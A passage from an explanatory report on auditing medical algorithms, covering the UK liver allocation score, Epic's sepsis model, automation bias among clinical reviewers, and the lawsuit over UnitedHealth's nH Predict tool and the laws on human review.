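- A simpler score based on need would include quality of life and more clinical measures than UKELD.
- Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients would be able to appeal against their priority.
- A public calculator would let patients and doctors work out a score.
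- Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and one system would cover cancer and rarer conditions.

PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, welcomed the proposals but called it "deeply concerning" that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. The monitors had identified changes worth making, but the service had not put them into its software, which is a different kind of failure from missing a fault.

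A score based on need could also leave the age gap in place. The present score depends mainly on how soon patients will die without a transplant, and younger patients usually survive longer without one. Whether the gap narrows will depend on how much weight quality of life has in the new score, and PSC Support accepts that no well-tested tool yet measures it for this purpose.

In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have. The service then began planning how to implement them, led by Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had written about the cancer fault, and Lisa Mumford, its head of transplant statistics. The service's description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still presents the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for ranking patients.

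On 2 December 2026 the service announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that doctors and families had objected to children waiting five times longer than adults.

### When the dangerous error is a miss

Epic's sepsis model is easier to audit than a model that predicts hopeless outcomes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the software alerts staff to patients who may be developing it. If the model misses a patient, the sepsis usually becomes apparent and the diagnosis is recorded, so auditors can count the miss.

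Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this in 2021, after hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the results were poor:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it correctly identified, so there was only one patient who might have benefited for every 38 alerts.

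In a later Michigan study, Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined when the model's scores rose. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect or treat sepsis, the model performed about as well as chance. Its scores had partly reflected what doctors already thought. Auditors can detect this problem in a silent run if they record the time of every prediction, test and prescription.

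A model that ranks patients poorly may still produce useful alerts. In a randomised trial of 598 patients in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed doctors and pharmacists the model's alerts for only some of the patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The pharmacists' involvement may explain part of the gain, and staff at another hospital might ignore the same alerts.

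These studies all tested the original model. In 2022 Epic released a new version with different inputs and a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to adjust it to their own patients before use. The studies' results, good or bad, therefore don't apply to the new version. Hospitals that adjust it separately may end up with different models, so each model needs its own validation, repeated after every major update.

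If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look false. Auditors who count only diagnosed sepsis would then underestimate a useful model. If a prediction of death leads clinicians to withdraw treatment, the patient may die because of that decision, and auditors who count only deaths would judge a dangerous model accurate.

### Who should audit

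The people who run a model have the data and know how it works, but they have reasons to defend it. In the liver scheme, the Liver Advisory Group both advises on how to allocate livers and monitors outcomes and fair access, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*. Each transplant centre has one vote. NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians helped to write both the favourable evaluation of the score and the regular monitoring reports.

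This does not make their figures wrong, and the official review still recommended major changes, but outsiders asked different questions. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team built the web calculator that Sarah Meredith used, which showed how the score treated individual patients. The Edinburgh researchers compared age groups at equal severity, while the service's summary reports mostly compared one year with another.

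A hospital can get some of this independence by giving the audit to statisticians who neither built nor bought the model, and letting them publish the results. The audit should also involve patients, who may notice harms that nobody chose to measure. NHS Blood and Transplant has recruited patient partners for its organ advisory groups, which cannot hold a valid meeting without them. For a model that influences the withdrawal of treatment, former intensive-care patients and bereaved relatives could have the same role.

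Auditors also need to check that the model's inputs are accurate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that transplant centres must send regular updates on every patient, because the score uses the latest results. If a centre forgets to send a new blood test result, the patient can lose priority even when the model has no fault, and checking the formula would not reveal the problem.

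### Reporting harm and suspending a model

Ordinary incident reports work best when something visible goes wrong, such as damage to a donor organ. Nobody would see anything to report when an algorithm wrongly ranks a patient eleventh for a liver, or when a falsely pessimistic prediction contributes to a death that everyone expected. Hospitals therefore need to record every prediction that staff could have acted on, along with the model version, its input data, the decision that followed and the reasons for that decision. Families and staff should be able to report a suspected error even if they cannot prove that the model caused it.

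A patient who recovers after the model predicted death is direct evidence of an error, and the hospital should investigate the case as seriously as it would a death. It should also report how many patients predicted to die continued to receive full treatment.

A hospital should agree before the launch on how many errors will suspend the model. The table shows how likely two possible rules are to take effect within 100 predictions of death, if all 100 patients receive full treatment:

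| True share of wrong verdicts | Suspend after one error | Suspend after three errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 63% | 8% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% |

Under the stricter rule, a hospital will often suspend a model that meets a 1% standard. For decisions about life support, that is usually a reasonable trade-off, because the hospital can reverse a suspension but not the error it might prevent. Doctors can continue to assess patients as they did before, and the hospital can restart the model if a review finds no wider fault.

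Neither rule works if doctors withdraw treatment from every patient the model marks, because no errors will appear. The hospital therefore also needs triggers that do not depend on recoveries. It should suspend the model if withdrawals become markedly more frequent or earlier, if important data go missing, or if an untested update changes the predictions. It should also stop using the model and validate it again when a new treatment improves survival, since the old death rates may no longer apply.

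Running charts can detect slower changes. NHS Blood and Transplant uses one type, called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far results depart from an expected baseline and signals when the total passes a limit. If a hospital resets the baseline after a year in which the model has already increased deaths, the new baseline will include the extra deaths.

Suspending an allocation score is harder, because someone must still decide who gets each liver, and a bad substitute could cause more deaths than the fault. The UK scheme has suspended its score once, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, because of Covid-19. During that time, transplant centres could give a liver to any clinically urgent patient, not only the one the score had selected, and surgeons performed 140 non-emergency adult transplants. The service could stop using the score at short notice because the centres still had doctors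 who knew how to choose a patient without it.

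## When human review catches a wrong prediction

Human review, which hospitals and insurers often cite in response to worries about a model, protects patients only if the person making the final decision disagrees with the model in the right cases. A doctor who reviews a prediction of death must be able to decide without the model, as surgeons did when they allocated livers without the score in 2020.

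### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model marks 100 patients as lost, and 5 of these predictions are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 2 of them in place. A deferential reviewer who catches 10% leaves 4.5 on average, which is hardly better than no review.

Reviewers also overturn correct verdicts, so some patients who cannot recover go through more treatment. The table assumes that the careful reviewer overturns 10% of the 95 correct verdicts and the deferential one 1%. The last two columns give the total harm when a wrongful withdrawal counts as 9 or 99 times as bad as a wrongful continuation.

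| Review | Wrong verdicts left | Correct verdicts overturned | Cost at 9 : 1 | Cost at 99 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 45 | 495 |
| Deferential | 4.5 | 1 | 41 | 446 |
| Careful | 2 | 9.5 | 28 | 208 |
| Overturns every verdict | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

At 9 to 1, careful review is the best of the four options. At 99 to 1, it removes more than half of the harm, but a hospital would do better to ignore the model. At that ratio, acting on the verdicts is worse than ignoring them if more than 1% are wrong, and after careful review 2 of the remaining 87.5 (2.3%) are wrong. A reviewer who overturns a tenth of the correct verdicts would have to catch about 83% of the errors to bring that rate down to 1%.

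To catch that many wrong predictions, a reviewer first needs independent judgment. A doctor who writes down an estimate before seeing the model's output can compare the two. But if the model's prediction was wrong because a report was misclassified, as happened with the cardiac arrest rules, an estimate based on the same report is not independent.

A reviewer also needs evidence that the model lacked. The doctor treating the 34-year-old woman can see that she took an overdose, a fact that is not among the model's inputs. Someone who sees only those inputs is much less likely to find a reason to doubt the prediction.

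Finding and checking that evidence takes time. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Even a qualified doctor cannot read a patient's notes in that time.

The reviewer must also have the authority to continue treatment, and must not suffer for using it. If a hospital asks doctors to justify disagreeing with a model but not agreeing with it, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Rewarding staff for matching the model's forecasts has the same effect.

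Even good reviewers may stop looking when errors are rare. If one prediction in 200 is wrong, a doctor who reviews one a week will encounter an error about once every four years, and may never learn of it if treatment stops. A hospital could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing in old cases where the model predicted death but the patient recovered with full treatment.

A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert may leave a treatable patient without antibiotics. Letting a human overrule these alerts protects some patients from unnecessary treatment but exposes others to a fatal delay.

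### Staff against the Riyadh program

*Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) compared human judgment with the Riyadh program, which predicted deaths from changes in patients' daily scores. Every day, two clinicians and the unit's nursing sisters classed each patient as "outcome unknown" or "will die", but nobody acted on any of the predictions.

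According to the study's abstract, between 7.7% and 16.7% of the staff's predictions of death were wrong, depending on who made them. The program made no false predictions. The patients the staff predicted would die were only partly the same as those the program identified. When the researchers counted only the staff predictions that the program confirmed, none was wrong, and these predictions covered 20% of the deaths.

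Requiring agreement is a cautious rule, since four in five of the patients who died would have stayed on treatment until doctors had other grounds for stopping. But the program made no errors in this study, so the rule could guard only against errors by the staff. The comparison therefore cannot show whether doctors and nurses would have caught the program's mistakes, such as the 24 false predictions in Glasgow.

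### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Researchers usually test for it by giving clinicians advice that contains deliberate errors.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If reviewers of the 100 verdicts caught between 20% and 46% of the errors, between 2.7 and 4 of the 5 mistakes would remain. This is only a rough guide, because grading a mammogram is a different task from judging a prognosis.

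Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians who use AI predictions. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when it came with an explanation. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

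The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For a biased model, they could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanations, and the small improvement over showing no explanations could have been due to chance. Most clinicians in the study did not know beforehand that AI models could be biased in this way.

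Training may not solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received deliberate errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result does not depend on how good the language model was. A better model would make errors less often, but doctors might trust it more.

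Recording one's own judgment first reduces the problem but does not remove it. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

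A design that keeps both opinions visible may work better. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. The clinician and a language model each assessed the case, and software then showed where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the model's opinion came first and 82% when the clinician's did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, so there is no sign that human review improved its average accuracy. For withdrawal of treatment, the average matters less than whether the reviewer catches the few errors that would be fatal.

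Fear of disagreeing on the record may also affect reviewers. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2023), six radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up scan. When the supposed AI wrongly flagged a problem, they made the same mistake in 86% of cases if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result, and in 81% if they believed it would not. Without any AI result, they made it in 51% of cases. The five-point difference is a small drawback of keeping the records that an audit needs, and a hospital can reduce it by promising not to use disagreements against staff.

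Reviewers may lose skill as well as independence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something other than the use of AI may explain the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital cannot assume that doctors who start as good reviewers will stay good at it.

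### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns whether an insurer's human review was genuine. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

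Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for such plans, and uses a model called nH Predict. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the model forecasts:

- how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and how much therapy they will have there
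- how much their physical function will improve
- what help they will need on leaving, and where similar patients went
- whether they may have to return to hospital.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that these forecasts determined when payment stopped. The plaintiffs say the company told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. If the target applied to each stay, one extra day on a 20-day forecast would exceed the forecast by 5%. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee could offset a stay that ran over its forecast only with others that ran under theirs. Either version would breach the condition that reviewers can disagree without a penalty. The plaintiffs also say that staff refused requests for the nH Predict reports because the reports were proprietary.

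UnitedHealth denies that the model decides coverage. In the process it describes, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. When a coordinator is unsure that a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's records under Medicare's criteria. The company says that these doctors do not rely on nH Predict to deny care, and that coordinators stopped using the tool in admission decisions in May 2023.

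Even if all of this is true, the model could still influence denials by affecting how often a stay is reviewed. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay should continue, although they can choose other dates. Payment can be stopped at each review. Suppose a patient who still needs care has a 5% chance of a wrongful denial at each one. Over three reviews, the risk rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The forecast could therefore affect the patient's risk even if a doctor made every decision without seeing it.

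### What the court has ordered

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The court will not decide whether each patient needed more care, so a victory for either side would not show whether nH Predict was accurate or whether UnitedHealth's denials were medically right.

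The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over much of the evidence on whether review was independent:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training material on nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | The model's data, rules and source code |
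| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The medical guidelines behind it |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors involved | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of its internal AI review board | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Projected savings on care after hospital from buying naviHealth | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

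Pay and discipline records can show whether employees were free to disagree with the forecasts, which the source code would not reveal. But without the model's data and rules, the plaintiffs will find it harder to measure the forecasts' accuracy. The public may learn little about either. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents will not be publicly available, although the litigation may reveal how the tool affects doctors' decisions.

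The court left for later the central question of whether nH Predict determines coverage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations and noted that the court has not certified a class, so the families cannot yet represent other patients. Under the May timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must ask for certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the judge extended one deadline by a month and told the parties to propose changes to the others.

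### Federal evidence on denials

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay. They cover 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* gives these figures for admission to nursing facilities:

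| | All 19 insurers | naviHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 14% |
| Appealed denials that insurers overturned | 95% | 97% |

Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own denials that were appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's.

The inspector's summary does not mention nH Predict, and the company says coordinators had stopped using it for admissions a year earlier. If so, doctors made these denials without the model, and nearly all of the denials that patients challenged were overturned. A doctor's signature on a denial is therefore weak evidence that the review was sound.

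The companion report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found lower reversal rates for long-term care hospitals (36%) and inpatient rehabilitation facilities (43%). Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 73% and 68% of requests for these facilities, respectively. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, so high denial rates can arise without this model.

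The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth took over the reviews and began using nH Predict for UnitedHealth's patients in the same year, so the rise could reflect the new contractor, the model or both.

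AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector had ignored the context of the denials, including missing documents. If an insurer refuses a request with incomplete records and approves it when the records arrive, the first reviewer may have judged well, but the patient's care still depended on someone sending the records. The inspector recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them. Medicare's managers neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open.

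### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because, they allege, patients won more than 90% of appeals against denials. UnitedHealth denies the figure and suggests that it comes from data on the whole market. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only denials that someone appealed.

By the inspector's figures, insurers would deny 1,200 of 10,000 requests for a nursing-facility place. Patients would appeal 216 of these denials and win 205 of those appeals. They would not appeal the other 984, and nobody knows how many of those would be wrong. In the table, every reversal counts as a corrected error.

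| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Share of all denials | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 17% | 2% |
| Half | 697 | 58% | 7% |
| All | 1,189 | 99% | 12% |

The 95% reversal rate is compatible with every row. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, so the rate may overstate how often the other denials were wrong. But many people may not appeal because they are too ill, have no relative to help or do not know that they can, and their denials could be wrong just as often.

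The share of patients who appeal is also in dispute. The plaintiffs put it at about 0.2%, but their source covers a different kind of insurance, plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. For Medicare Advantage, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed 11.5% of denied requests and won at least part of what they asked for in 80.7% of those appeals.

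None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict, because the model does not output denials. It forecasts, among other things, how many days a patient will stay, so its error is the difference between that forecast and the time the patient needed. Ordinary records may not show this error. If an insurer stops paying on the forecast day and the patient goes home because they cannot afford to stay, the recorded length of stay will match the forecast. If that stay is then added to the database used for later patients, it will count as evidence for the forecast that helped cause it.

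A high reversal rate is still a serious warning. By the inspector's figures, at least 17% of denials were overturned. The appeals also show that a second review, often with new evidence, can catch errors, but few patients get one. Suppose insurers wrongly deny 100 requests, and those patients appeal as often as others do. Eighteen appeal and 17 win, which leaves 83 errors. This review corrects 95% of the errors that reach it but only 17% of all errors, not far above the deferential reviewer's 10%.

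Lokken's family could pay while they disputed the decision. For patients who cannot, an appeal may restore the payment but not the weeks of therapy they missed.

### What the law asks of reviewers

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It forbids health insurers to let AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base its determination solely on group data. But federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so the Act would probably not have helped a patient like Lokken even in California.

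Medicare Advantage has similar rules. An insurer must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a suitably qualified health professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. On appeal, a doctor who took no part in the original decision must review the case. Under February 2024 guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, as nH Predict does, but it may not end coverage on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition.

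This guidance ensures that the review has new evidence, which is one of the most useful conditions for catching a wrong prediction. It doesn't stop an insurer from using the model to help choose the reassessment date, or from rewarding staff whose decisions match the forecast.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply to medical devices, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Warning people about automation bias is the weakest of these measures, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice.

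Where the law permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 of the GDPR lets that person give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation cannot escape these duties by adding an employee who approves everything. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

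The table compares these rules with the five conditions for effective review:

| Condition | California SB 1120 | Medicare Advantage | EU AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment | A professional must decide | A professional reviews denials; a different doctor hears the appeal | Awareness of automation bias | More than token involvement, under guidance |
| Evidence the model lacked | Patient's history and circumstances | The same, and a new assessment before a stay ends | Not specified | The person can give their view |
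| Enough time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority to disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under guidance |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

All four give the reviewer authority, at least on paper, but none requires that reviewers get enough time or protects those who often disagree with the model. None requires doctors to record their own judgment before they see the model's prediction. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, a company could get qualified doctors to sign every denial and still pressure the staff who decide which cases reach those doctors.

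The rules also leave out most decisions to withdraw life support. The Californian and Medicare rules govern what insurers pay for, not what a hospital does with a mortality score. Article 22 seldom applies where a doctor decides. The AI Act will cover many medical models, but it does not require a second person to confirm a prediction of death. Its strictest form of review applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.
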